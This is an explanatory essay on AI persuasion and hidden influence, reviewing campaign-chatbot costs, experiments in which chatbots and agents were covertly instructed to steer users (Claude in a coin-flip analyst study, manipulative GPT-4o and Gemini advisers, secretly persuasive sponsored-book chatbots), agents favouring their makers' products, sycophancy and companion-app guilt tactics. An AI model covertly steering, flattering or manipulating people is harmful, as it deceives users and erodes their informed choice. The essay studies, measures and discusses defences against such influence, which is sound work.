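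The Spokesman-Review quotes a similar warning from Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, who expected it to be very hard to get people to engage with campaign chatbots outside experiments. Campaigns may also make the problem worse for one another by sending too many messages. A woman in Cleveland told NPR she was getting up to five political texts a day and felt "super, super annoyed". Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with technology, said political texting worked until campaigns overused it.

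Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to estimate the cost of both steps. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. It raised support by about 13 percentage points, and so did a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. After five weeks, a little more than half of each effect remained.

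The second experiment compared a newer chatbot with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. The chatbot did no better than the advertisements, and on one measure it did slightly worse. The *Nature* study found a large advantage for chatbots, but it compared them with advertisements tested in earlier elections. Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by assigning people to a chatbot or an advertisement within the same experiment.

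But their chatbots may have been unusually weak. They followed lessons from door-to-door canvassing, such as building rapport and showing compassion, and typically wrote under 300 words in a whole conversation. The AI that beat elite debaters in 2026 wrote about that much in a single reply.

After adding the cost of reaching people, Chen and colleagues produced the estimate Simon cites of roughly $50 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. But they thought traditional methods were much easier to use on a large scale. A campaign can quickly buy more views for an advertisement but may not find enough additional people who want to chat.

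The cost per persuaded person is roughly the cost of getting one person to take part, divided by the share who change their minds. If it costs $5 to get someone into a conversation, and one person in ten is persuaded, each persuaded person costs $50. A chatbot that is twice as persuasive cuts this to $25. But once the willing people have taken part, the next ones may cost $10 each to recruit, which brings the cost per persuaded person back to $50.

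The texting example is less favourable. If each text costs three cents, a million texts cost $30,000, or $176 to $353 per vote for 85 to 170 votes. Including the shorter conversations lowers the cost to between $98 and $126 per vote, about the same as the traditional $100.

These prices also aren't the price of a vote. Kalla co-wrote both this estimate and the review that found an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. If that effect really is zero, no amount of spending would win a vote. Both findings can be right because Chen and colleagues measured opinions on policies right after people had seen a message. Someone can warm to lower college fees for immigrants and still vote for the party that opposes the policy.

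The attention bottleneck mainly affects campaigns that have to seek out voters. A company that runs a chatbot doesn't need to buy its users' attention, because they come with their own questions. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the main chatbots had 121 million users a day in March 2025, and expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots. If one in 1,000 of those users asked about an election, there would be 121,000 political conversations a day, at least four times as many as Vector Political had reported for the whole year so far.

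## AI influence that people do not notice

People often take an AI assistant's advice, so an assistant that secretly favoured one answer would be the closest modern counterpart to James Vicary's flashing slogans. Unlike Vicary's audience, who supposedly couldn't see the message, the assistant's user could read every word and would be unaware only of the purpose behind it.

In recent experiments, researchers have secretly given AI systems an aim and measured how many people went along with it. Many did, and most of them didn't report noticing anything. But in nearly all of these experiments, the researchers had told the AI to steer people. There is much less evidence on how often ordinary products steer their users, or how this affects them.

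### The coin-flip experiment

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a study of AI agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps, such as writing and running code. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent keep the important decisions for themselves. To test this, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics used to work out what caused what (*Who’s Aligned to Whom?*).

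The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data about a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate what a paid advisory programme had done for the farms, then recommend expanding it or closing it. On the way they faced four questions of method, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per dollar of operating costs
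- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to bigger producers
- whether to assess the programme for all members or only for the farms enrolled in it
- whether to compare the farms' levels of output or the changes in their output over time

A competent analyst could defend either answer to each question, but the recommendation can depend on which answers the analyst chooses. Suppose the advice raises a farm's yield by 5% and its costs by 10%. The analyst can correctly report that yield per hectare rose, which makes the programme look like a success, or that yield per dollar fell by about 4.5%, which makes it look like a waste of money.

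For each analyst and each question, a coin flip decided which option Claude would favour, and another decided which final recommendation it would favour. The researchers put the results into instructions that the analysts couldn't see. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the instructions told Claude to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

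Without the coin flips, agreement between Claude and the analysts would be weak evidence of influence, because Claude might have recommended what most analysts would have chosen anyway. A coin flip has no connection with the data or anyone's training, so analysts who ignored Claude would have matched its assigned option about half the time. On the four questions of method, the analysts matched it 86% of the time.

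This doesn't mean that Claude determined 86% of the choices, because some would have matched by luck. If Claude settled 72 out of 100 choices and the analysts made the other 28 independently, half of the 28 would still match, and 72 plus 14 makes 86. The paper reports the effect in the same way: analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when Claude favoured it than when Claude favoured the alternative. Chance can't explain a gap of this size. Over about 200 choices, it would produce around 100 matches, typically give or take 7, and there were about 172. (One analyst's choices may be related to each other, which widens the margin, but not nearly enough.)

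The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend what Claude favoured, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time. However, the coin flips for the four earlier questions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, so it deserves less confidence than the 86%. If the result holds up, an agent could largely determine a conclusion without arguing for it.

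### Did the analysts know?

When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated Claude's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned Claude in any answer, and about half rated the recommendation as more their own than Claude's.

*Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) describes the analysts as "apparently completely unconsciously" passing off Claude's analysis as theirs, which goes further than the evidence. People who explain a decision usually give their reason without saying who suggested it. An analyst who had heard the same argument from a colleague might not have mentioned the colleague either. Herdağdelen and colleagues themselves say that the analysts may have been persuaded or may simply have gone along.

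The analysts knew they were getting advice, but not that somebody had made it one-sided. Although six of them guessed that the study was about AI's influence on people, Wright reports that none suspected a coin flip had decided Claude's preferences.

Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Claude gave honest reasons that the analysts could inspect and reject, as in rational persuasion. But it rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and the analysts, unlike people listening to a lawyer in court, had no reason to think they were hearing only one side.

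According to KIberblick, Claude stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. So most of the time Claude probably supplied a view before the analyst had one, rather than changing the analyst's mind. But analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when Claude disagreed.

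There are good reasons not to apply the 86% to other work. The cooperative was fictional and the data were synthetic, so a bad recommendation could not harm any real farmer. The analysts knew the methods but were new to agriculture, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers also registered their plan only after 17 people had started. Most importantly, both options were defensible. When two answers are about equally good, taking the assistant's suggestion does little harm and saves time, so people might defer much less if they thought one answer was wrong.

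People also fail to acknowledge influence from other humans. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced the agents' valuations as much as the students', although the agents had seven to nine years of experience on average. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, but the agents largely denied it and attributed their valuations to professional judgment.

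Expertise may still help people catch errors. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who took a company's data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to check the agent's work. This is weak counterevidence because the sample is so small. Checking for errors also wouldn't have helped the analysts in Anthropic's study much, because the options they accepted weren't errors.

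For this task, the experiment very clearly answers the second of the four questions, whether the influence changed anything. Its answer to the third, whether people failed to notice, is a partial yes. Because the researchers assigned the preferences themselves, the experiment can't show that anyone uses Claude this way. It also can't show that the effect would be as large in real work.

Another test suggests that AI agents have preferences even when no one assigns them any. With no side to take, Claude chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Coin flips would push analysts in different directions and mostly cancel out over many studies, whereas a model's usual preferences would push everyone who used it the same way. Ten analysts who reached the same conclusion would then seem to have judged independently, even if much of their agreement came from using the same assistant.

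### Suggestions while writing

An assistant can also influence people who haven't asked for advice. In the writing experiment from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI's one-sided text suggestions shifted people's beliefs, and most people didn't notice the slant.

This is better evidence about awareness than the analysts' failure to mention Claude, because it concerns whether people saw the slant. Some may still have noticed a slant and forgotten it, or thought the suggestions were merely poor. The experiment also doesn't establish why beliefs moved. People may have found the suggested arguments convincing, or they may have accepted a sentence to save typing and then adjusted their opinion to fit what they had written. The second explanation would be more worrying, because the writer would never have weighed the argument. Giving another group the same suggestions as a list to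 read, without any writing, would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

Claude's arguments to the analysts were honest, and neither option was bad for them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advisers that worked against the user. The 233 participants considered hypothetical decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The worse products included one that probably didn't exist and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. The worse ways of handling a quarrel or criticism included avoidance and self-blame.

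Participants rated the options before and after talking with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns. Some got a neutral adviser, while others got one with a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering them to a particular bad option, 50 for another bad one and nothing for the best one. A third group's adviser had the same scoring system and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt and false urgency. All the advisers had information about the participant's personality.

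With the secretly scored adviser, people switched to a harmful option in about 61% of the financial decisions and 42% of the emotional ones. With the neutral adviser, they did so in either 28% or 36% of the financial decisions (the paper gives both figures) and 13% of the emotional ones. People switched to the best option in 32% of the financial decisions with the neutral adviser, but in only 5% with the adviser that was scored on steering them away from it.

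The final version of the study appeared in *PNAS* in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that in this version the shift towards worse options reached 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones.

Between 76% and 87% of the people with a manipulative adviser called it helpful. That is a poor test of whether they noticed the manipulation, because people can suspect an adviser's motives and still find it helpful. Some participants mentioned possible ulterior motives without being asked, which is a better clue. In the financial scenarios, 13% of those with the plain manipulative adviser did so, as did 29% of those whose adviser also had the list of tactics. In the emotional scenarios, 10% or fewer did. Others may have been suspicious without saying so.

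The list of tactics didn't reliably make the adviser more effective, so someone who wanted to mislead people with a chatbot wouldn't need to know any psychology. The list may have made the adviser easier to catch, but with about 40 people in each group, the difference between 13% and 29% could be due to chance.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger series of experiments by Google DeepMind. The 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, either discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro or, in the control group, read information cards. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the covert goal but told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. Afterwards, participants could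 act on their opinions, including by committing money.

Gemini used manipulative techniques when told to, and in these settings it could change both beliefs and behaviour. The effects differed between topics and between countries, so a result about British voters may not apply to Indian investors. How often the model used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how well it persuaded people.

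The control group's cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows how much the conversation added to slanted information. This is a harder test than a comparison with no information. But the measure of success includes changes that came from good arguments, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". The experiments show that a model with a covert goal can influence people, but they give weaker evidence that the manipulative techniques caused the influence.

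These results fit the earlier experiments on open persuasion, in which telling a chatbot to use facts worked better than telling it to use psychological methods. In both kinds of experiment, what the AI argues for and which facts it mentions seem to matter more than any special technique. That makes hidden steering harder to detect, because an inspector could look for guilt trips and false urgency in a conversation, but an omitted argument leaves no trace there.

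### Paid recommendations

Companies have a reason to put hidden aims into chatbots, because AI is expensive to run and advertisers will pay. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested the effect of such aims on 2,012 regular e-book readers, who chose a real book from a large Kindle catalogue. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

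Some readers used an ordinary search engine, and others used a chatbot based on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Afterwards the researchers asked them whether the system had favoured any products and, if so, which ones. Each reader was scored on the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The detection score is the average across readers.

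| How the system promoted the books | Readers who chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

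The persuasive chatbot nearly tripled the search engine's result, and nearly all the increase came from the instruction to persuade. A chatbot that only put sponsored books first did about as well as the search engine, so the increase wasn't due to people trusting anything a chatbot shows them. Selling the top place in a chatbot's list is therefore much milder than letting advertisers influence what the chatbot says.

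Hiding the persuasion made it weaker. Compared with neutral placement, the chatbot that made no effort to hide its persuasion gained 34 percentage points and the secretive one about 14, so concealment removed roughly three-fifths of the effect. A 14-point gain would still be worth a great deal to a bookseller, and only 15% of the secretive chatbot's users reported any bias. With flashed messages like Vicary's, making the message harder to see eventually removed the effect, but the secretive chatbot still had a substantial effect even though most people noticed nothing.

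The readers don't seem to have regretted their books much. They could exchange the book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the exchange again, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as suitable as the others. An advertiser with a poor or overpriced product would gain more from hidden promotion, and its customers would regret their purchases more.

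This experiment provides the best evidence on awareness because it compared people's suspicions with a known list of products. The choice was also real, although the reader got the book for free. The results may not apply to choosing a mortgage or a medicine, where people would probably check more carefully but also know less about the products.

### Steering without instructions

Agents may also favour an option without anyone telling them to. Mireshghallah (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, ran 325,000 tests on 13 personal agents with access to information about their users. The agents had to choose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users who made the same request as everyone else. They could infer wealth even from emails unrelated to the task.

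This could be reasonable service, because rich people often prefer a more convenient flight. But some agents took wealth into account even when the user had asked for the cheapest option, which is hard to call helpful. Using privacy settings to block financial details removed most of the difference, but blocking other details could increase it by up to 40% for insurance.

Agents can also favour the company that made them. *The Quiet Bundling* reports tests in which coding agents wrote programs that needed to call an AI model. Given a free choice, Claude chose Anthropic's tools more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always chose OpenAI's. When told that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched and Claude didn't. A harmless explanation is that each agent knows its own company's tools best, though the reason doesn't change what the customer pays.

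The agents in these tests steered without being told to, which answers a version of the first question. The tests had no human participants, so they can't show whether a person would have accepted the recommendation or noticed the pattern. This matters less when the agent makes the purchase itself, because it doesn't have to persuade anyone. A single customer would also see nothing odd, since the slant appears only when somebody compares rich and poor users who asked for the same thing.

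### Companions and flatterers

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Their makers often earn more when people stay longer, which gives them a reason to make leaving difficult. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found AI systems using guilt, fear of missing out and appeals for sympathy. Finding such messages shows that the techniques are in use, but not whether they work. People might ignore the messages, or find them so annoying that they delete the app.

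A company could test whether guilt keeps people talking by randomly assigning half its users a chatbot that says a plain goodbye when they want to leave and half one that says a reproachful goodbye. Comparing how long each group stays afterwards would show whether the tactic works. The company could also ask users a week later whether they were glad they had stayed, because a lonely person may really want another ten minutes of conversation. People can usually recognise a guilt trip, but that doesn't make it easy to resist.

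Excessive agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, is harder to notice. Companies train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, and people tend to like hearing that they are right. Smith and colleagues explain that this training can unintentionally reward agreeable answers, which reinforce what users already think and may make them more dependent on the chatbot's advice.

Ordinary persuasion experiments would miss much of the effect of an agreeable chatbot. Someone who is 80% sure that a quarrel was their sister's fault may become only 90% sure when the chatbot agrees. That ten-point change looks modest, but it could determine whether they apologise or don't speak to her for a year. A useful experiment would randomly assign people to an agreeable or a more critical chatbot and then record what they did about the quarrel.

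The most alarming accounts concern users who developed delusions or harmed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot, and some of these cases have led to lawsuits. If a chatbot encouraged a delusion, anyone can read it in the transcript, which is more evidence than the families in the Judas Priest trial had. But the transcript can't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has 100 million users, and that 20 in every 100,000 people would have a first psychotic episode in a given year whatever software they used. Then 20,000 users would have one that year even if the chatbot caused none of them. Many would have discussed their delusions with it, because people talk about what is on their minds, and some of those transcripts would look terrible. If the chatbot also caused 1,000 extra episodes, that would be a disaster, but it would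 raise the total by only 5%, and nobody could detect the increase by collecting cases.

Case reports therefore justify investigation, but they are a poor way to estimate how common the harm is. They can also show developers bad behavior that needs fixing. If a chatbot tells a suicidal person that their plan makes sense, its maker can fix that before anyone has worked out how often such replies change what people do.

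### Labels, warnings and live explanations

Disclosing the hidden influence did surprisingly little to reduce it in the book experiment. With a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, 55.5% of readers chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The result is also compatible with a real reduction of up to about 12 points, so it doesn't prove that labels are useless. Even among readers who saw the labels, the detection score was only 35%. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers may not have connected the label with bias in what the chatbot told them.

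The labels may have had little effect because the sponsored books were no worse than the others. A reader who liked the sound of one had little reason to reject it over a label. A label might work better on a bad product, where closer attention would help the reader.

Smith and colleagues tried a more detailed disclosure. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface called DISARM, which marked manipulative passages during the conversation, named the tactic, and explained how it might affect the user and what aim it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people without the interface.

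One of 12 people interviewed about an early version said the chatbot had seemed to be "trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and that the tags made this clearer. Hardly anyone used a side panel that listed every tactic used so far, because it held too much information. People also lost interest in the explanations when the manipulation was obvious, so the researchers made the chatbot subtler for the main experiment.

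The 78% is the largest protective effect in any of these experiments, but everyone in this one talked to a manipulative chatbot, so rejecting its advice was always the right response. The experiment can't show whether false alarms from the same interface would make people reject good advice from an honest chatbot. Adding a group with an honest adviser would test this. Somebody would also have to provide the interface in ordinary life, and a company that profits from steering its users has little reason to.

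Disclosure also weakened open political persuasion in the British experiment with 1,500 people. Together, the results suggest that telling people what a chatbot is trying to achieve helps more than labeling a product. But the results come from different tasks, and no experiment has compared the two kinds of disclosure.

Naming manipulation tactics would have done little to help Anthropic's analysts, because Claude used no notable ones. KIberblick suggests that people write down their own view before asking an agent, then ask it for the best argument on the other side. The first suggestion may not be enough on its own, since analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when Claude disagreed. The second looks more promising, because it would supply the arguments that Claude left out. Researchers could test it fairly easily in the coin-flip experiment by giving half of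 the analysts an agent that has to present both options before recommending one.

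## What past false alarms can and cannot say about AI

Nobody knows how well the experiments on hidden AI influence carry over to ordinary use. Without measurements, people often reason from history. Ernest Dichter, James Vicary and Cambridge Analytica all promised far more than anyone could show they had delivered, so perhaps the people who now warn about AI are exaggerating too.

### The case for expecting another false alarm

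Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, placed fears about AI-written misinformation in an "old and broad family of moral panics". Resemblance to earlier panics would be weak evidence on its own that these fears are exaggerated. But Simon and his colleagues also explained why mass persuasion usually has less effect than expected, and most of their explanation applies to AI as well.

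Scarce attention is one reason to expect little effect from AI-written misinformation. The internet already holds more misinformation than anyone could read, and most people see very little of it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gave the example of an opinion article. Hiring someone to write it might cost a few thousand dollars, but getting many people to read it on Facebook costs much more. If the writing costs $3,000 and the promotion $50,000, using an AI that writes for free cuts the total by only about 6%.

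People may also be harder to fool than they look. Mercier argues that if listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening, much as animals in dark caves lose their sight. People therefore check what they hear against what they already believe and how much they trust the speaker. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier concludes that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion by politicians, advertisers and religious leaders fail.

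The alarms keep coming partly because people tend to think that others are more easily influenced than they are themselves. Someone who shrugs off an advertisement may still worry about its effect on the neighbours.

Simon and Altay (2025) support the argument with measurements in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. In an analysis of more than a thousand estimates for consumer brands, spending 10% more on advertising raised short-term sales by 1.2% on average, and the median increase was only 0.5%. An experiment that removed political advertisements from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 American election found no detectable effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates.

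Before the 2024 elections, some commentators predicted a "tech-enabled Armageddon", while Simon, Altay and Mercier said that AI's effects would be modest at best. Simon and Altay later looked back at those elections and found no sign of the predicted upheaval. Because the forecast of modest effects was made in advance, it supports the argument more strongly than an explanation offered afterwards would.

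The success of chatbots in later experiments doesn't clearly refute Mercier's theory. His *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021) says people are largely immune to mass persuasion, but can change their minds when a source has earned their trust or offers good arguments. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, calls the chatbots' success good news for human rationality, because they persuaded people mainly with evidence and arguments.

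But that exception is large if a machine can produce a good-sounding argument for almost anything. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, a chatbot that was free to invent evidence could increase belief in them roughly as much as it could reduce it.

### Which alarms get remembered

Histories of persuasion panics are a biased sample, because writers choose the cases that look foolish in hindsight. People now remember the justified alarms as cases of fraud or public health problems, which other books cover. Suppose that half of 40 alarms about new kinds of influence proved right. If a history of panics includes 18 of the 20 false alarms and two of the 20 justified ones, 90% of its cases are false alarms, though the true share was 50%.

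People with different interests can draw the opposite conclusion from the same century. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, published an essay after Facebook had experimented on its users by changing the mood of the posts they saw. The essay argues that the last century's fears of manipulation were mostly "legitimate and well-founded", and points to the role of propaganda in some of the century's greatest catastrophes. This argument also has a weakness, since heavy use of propaganda by governments during a catastrophe doesn't show that the propaganda did much to cause it.

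Even an unbiased list would leave some doubt. Laplace's rule of succession predicts the next case from a short record by adding one imaginary case of each outcome to the real ones. After eight false alarms in a row, it gives a 1 in 10 chance that the ninth alarm is justified. After only three, the chance is 1 in 5. There are probably fewer independent cases than there appear to be, because the scare about letters hidden in ice cubes grew out of the popcorn story.

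### Tobacco marketing to the young

Some alarms about commercial influence have proved right, and tobacco is the best-documented example. In a ruling quoted by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the American judge Gladys Kessler found that tobacco companies had marketed to people under 21 since the 1950s to recruit "replacement smokers". The companies had long said that their marketing only moved smokers between brands and did not lead young people to start.

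The ruling settles whether companies used the technique, but not how many teenagers smoked because of it. Nobody has run a randomised trial, and it would be hard to justify showing children cigarette advertisements to see who took up smoking. A review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, covers 19 studies that instead followed more than 29,000 young nonsmokers. In 18 of the studies, those who were more aware of tobacco advertising or more receptive to it were more likely to try smoking or become smokers.

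The reviewers concluded that advertising was a cause of smoking. The link was fairly strong, it grew with exposure, it appeared in study after study, and the exposure came before the smoking.

In *Tobacco advertising, cross-over effects, and US adolescent progression*, Trinidad, Pierce and colleagues (2026) followed 7,506 Americans aged 12 to 17 who had never used tobacco, for a median of seven years. At the start, they showed each participant 20 advertisements and classed anyone who remembered or liked at least one as receptive. Later, 24.0% of the receptive group were using tobacco or e-cigarettes, compared with 16.9% of the others. After adjustment for factors including age, parents' education and tobacco use at home, the receptive group's odds of use were 46% higher, which would correspond to a rate of about 23%, compared with 16.9%.

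Teenagers who were already drawn to nicotine may have liked the advertisements for that reason. One hint of this is that those who responded only to advertisements for other tobacco products were about as likely to end up vaping daily as those who responded to e-cigarette advertisements. Trinidad and colleagues think that advertising one product promotes the others, but a general interest in nicotine would produce the same pattern. *What is Learned from Longitudinal Studies of Advertising and Youth Drinking and Smoking?*, a critical assessment of this kind of research, also points out that all the information on exposure comes from the young people themselves.

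Bans on tobacco advertising provide a different kind of evidence. BMJ Group describes an analysis of 16 studies with about half a million participants, in which bans were associated with 20% lower odds of smoking and a 37% lower risk of starting. Most of these studies had no direct comparison group, and a country that introduces a ban may raise tobacco taxes at the same time.

Still, the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. An interest in nicotine could explain why some teenagers liked the advertisements, but not why fewer people start smoking after a ban. That decline could be due to a new tax, but a tax wouldn't explain why teenagers who are receptive to advertising are more likely to take up tobacco than others in the same country. Advertising would explain both findings, and the American Surgeon General concluded in 2012 that it was a cause of smoking among young people.

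A half-hour laboratory test would probably have missed this effect. The advertisements were in plain view, no single one needed to have much influence, and the audience saw them for years while growing up. Much of the harm came from the product, since nicotine can keep someone smoking long after they have forgotten the advertisement. The nearest AI equivalent is probably a companion app that a child uses every day, and we can't learn much about its effects from short experiments on adults' political opinions.

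### Why the old techniques failed

Past failures are a guide to AI only where the reasons for them still apply. Subliminal messages failed because people take almost no meaning from words they can't see, which is irrelevant to a chatbot whose arguments anyone can read. Cambridge Analytica's failure is more relevant because the company relied on tailoring messages to people's personalities, and personal information also added little to the chatbots' effect. Campaigns are still limited by how little attention people have to give them, but chatbot companies don't face this limit.

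Chatbots can also reply to people, which films and posters could not. Mercier accepted in the interview that this could matter. He thought the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade many more of his readers if he could talk to each of them and answer their objections. He said any gain from AI would come from this kind of personal reply, but he doubted that anyone could do it on a large scale, because people don't have the time.

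Chatbots now hold conversations on that scale, though mostly about other things. In the British experiments, being able to reply gave chatbots a real but not overwhelming advantage over written messages. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people and then mislead them, calling it "entirely speculative". Companion apps have since made such relationships common, but there is still little evidence that anyone is using them to spread misinformation.

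People's defences may also work less well against a machine. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) accepts Mercier's argument about human speakers, whose reputations suffer over time if they are confidently wrong. Listeners can therefore treat confidence as a rough sign of knowledge. But a chatbot writes just as fluently when it is wrong. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) suggests that the training that makes chatbots useful may also help them get past people's normal caution.

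This hypothesis is plausible but has little direct evidence so far. If people were especially wary of machines, labelling a message as AI-written should make it less persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues report that earlier research has found that it doesn't. Perhaps people trust AI too readily, or they judge the argument and don't much care who wrote it. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people good and bad arguments, each labelled as written by an AI or by a human. If people accept more bad arguments when they think an AI wrote them, they are trusting the source too much.

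The low cost of AI writing matters more for conversations than for articles. A newspaper can print one article for a million readers, so getting it written for free saves little per reader, but a million conversations used to require a great deal of human labour. Someone still has to get people to take part in conversations with an AI.

Companies can also get faster and more specific feedback now. An advertiser in the 1950s might wait months for sales figures that also reflected the weather and the price. A chatbot company can see how each user responds and use this to train the next model. The British experiments showed that this kind of training can make a chatbot more persuasive, at least about politics. Outsiders rarely see the training records that would show whether a company rewards its public chatbot for changing people's minds or keeping them talking.

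### How far evidence should move a sceptic

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability with new evidence, helps show how much weight to give history. It multiplies the starting odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers in the example below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that, judging by past alarms, a new claim about powerful persuasion has a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9. The company selling the technique then issues a press release. Sellers do this whether or not their technique works, so the release might be only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. Vicary's press conference should have raised people's confidence in his claim by a similarly small amount.

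A sound randomised experiment then finds the effect, a result 20 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Starting again from 10%, the probability that the claim is true rises to about 69% (odds of 20 to 9). For example, 10 of every 100 such claims would be true. If experiments confirmed eight of those (80%) and between three and four of the 90 false ones (4%), about 69% of the confirmed claims would be true.

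| Chance at the start | After a press release | After one sound experiment | After two independent ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 17% | 80% |
| 10% | 14% | 69% | 98% |
| 50% | 60% | 95% | 99.8% |

Good evidence soon outweighs the initial estimate. Someone who at first gives the claim a 1% chance of being true because of the popcorn story should still think it probably true after two good experiments support it. But the second experiment counts in full only if it could go wrong in different ways from the first. If participants in both are paid to chat, both may exaggerate the effect on people who aren't paid.

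How much past false alarms matter also depends on the claim. They hardly matter to the claim that a chatbot can shift people's stated opinions in a paid conversation, because so many experiments have shown it. The same experiments are much weaker evidence that AI is deciding elections. If their results are twice as likely when that claim is true as when it is false, they raise a 10% chance that it is true to about 18%. Someone can therefore accept all the chatbot studies and still reasonably doubt that AI is deciding elections.

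How worried to be about an unlikely threat also depends on how much harm a wrong judgment would do. Simon and Altay accept that overreacting to AI may on average do less harm than underreacting, but they warn that alarm is also harmful, for example when it reduces trust in elections.

### What a null result rules out

If an experiment finds no effect, the claim it tested should seem less likely, but how much less depends on the experiment's size. The sound experiment in the example misses two of the 10 true claims and correctly finds nothing for about 86 of the 90 false ones, so a null result lowers the chance that a claim is true from 10% to about 2%. A tiny experiment might detect a real effect only one time in ten, so it would miss nine of the 10 true claims, and a null result would lower the chance only to about 9%.

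Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size the power of a study. Researchers often aim for 80% power at a 5% significance level. This means that they would detect an effect of that size in four studies out of five, and that a treatment with no effect would produce a false alarm in one study out of 20. With two equal groups, the smallest effect a study can detect on these terms is roughly

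2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ number of people per group)

The standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. With 1,000 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point opinion scale, the study can detect an effect of about 3 points.

If the two groups in that study had exactly equal results, the plausible range for the true effect would be about −2.2 to +2.2 points. That would rule out the ten-point effects found in many chatbot experiments, but not an effect of one point.

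Votes are harder to study because each person either votes for a candidate or doesn't. In a close race, the standard deviation of this outcome is about 50 percentage points.

| Effect to detect | People per group, opinion scale | People per group, vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 390 |
| 3 points | 1,100 | 4,400 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 39,000 |
| Half a point | 39,000 | 157,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Researchers can reduce that number by asking people beforehand how they plan to vote, because most won't change their minds. If the earlier answers correlated at 0.9 with the later ones, the number needed would fall from 157,000 to about 30,000, which is still far more than in any of the chatbot experiments on voters.

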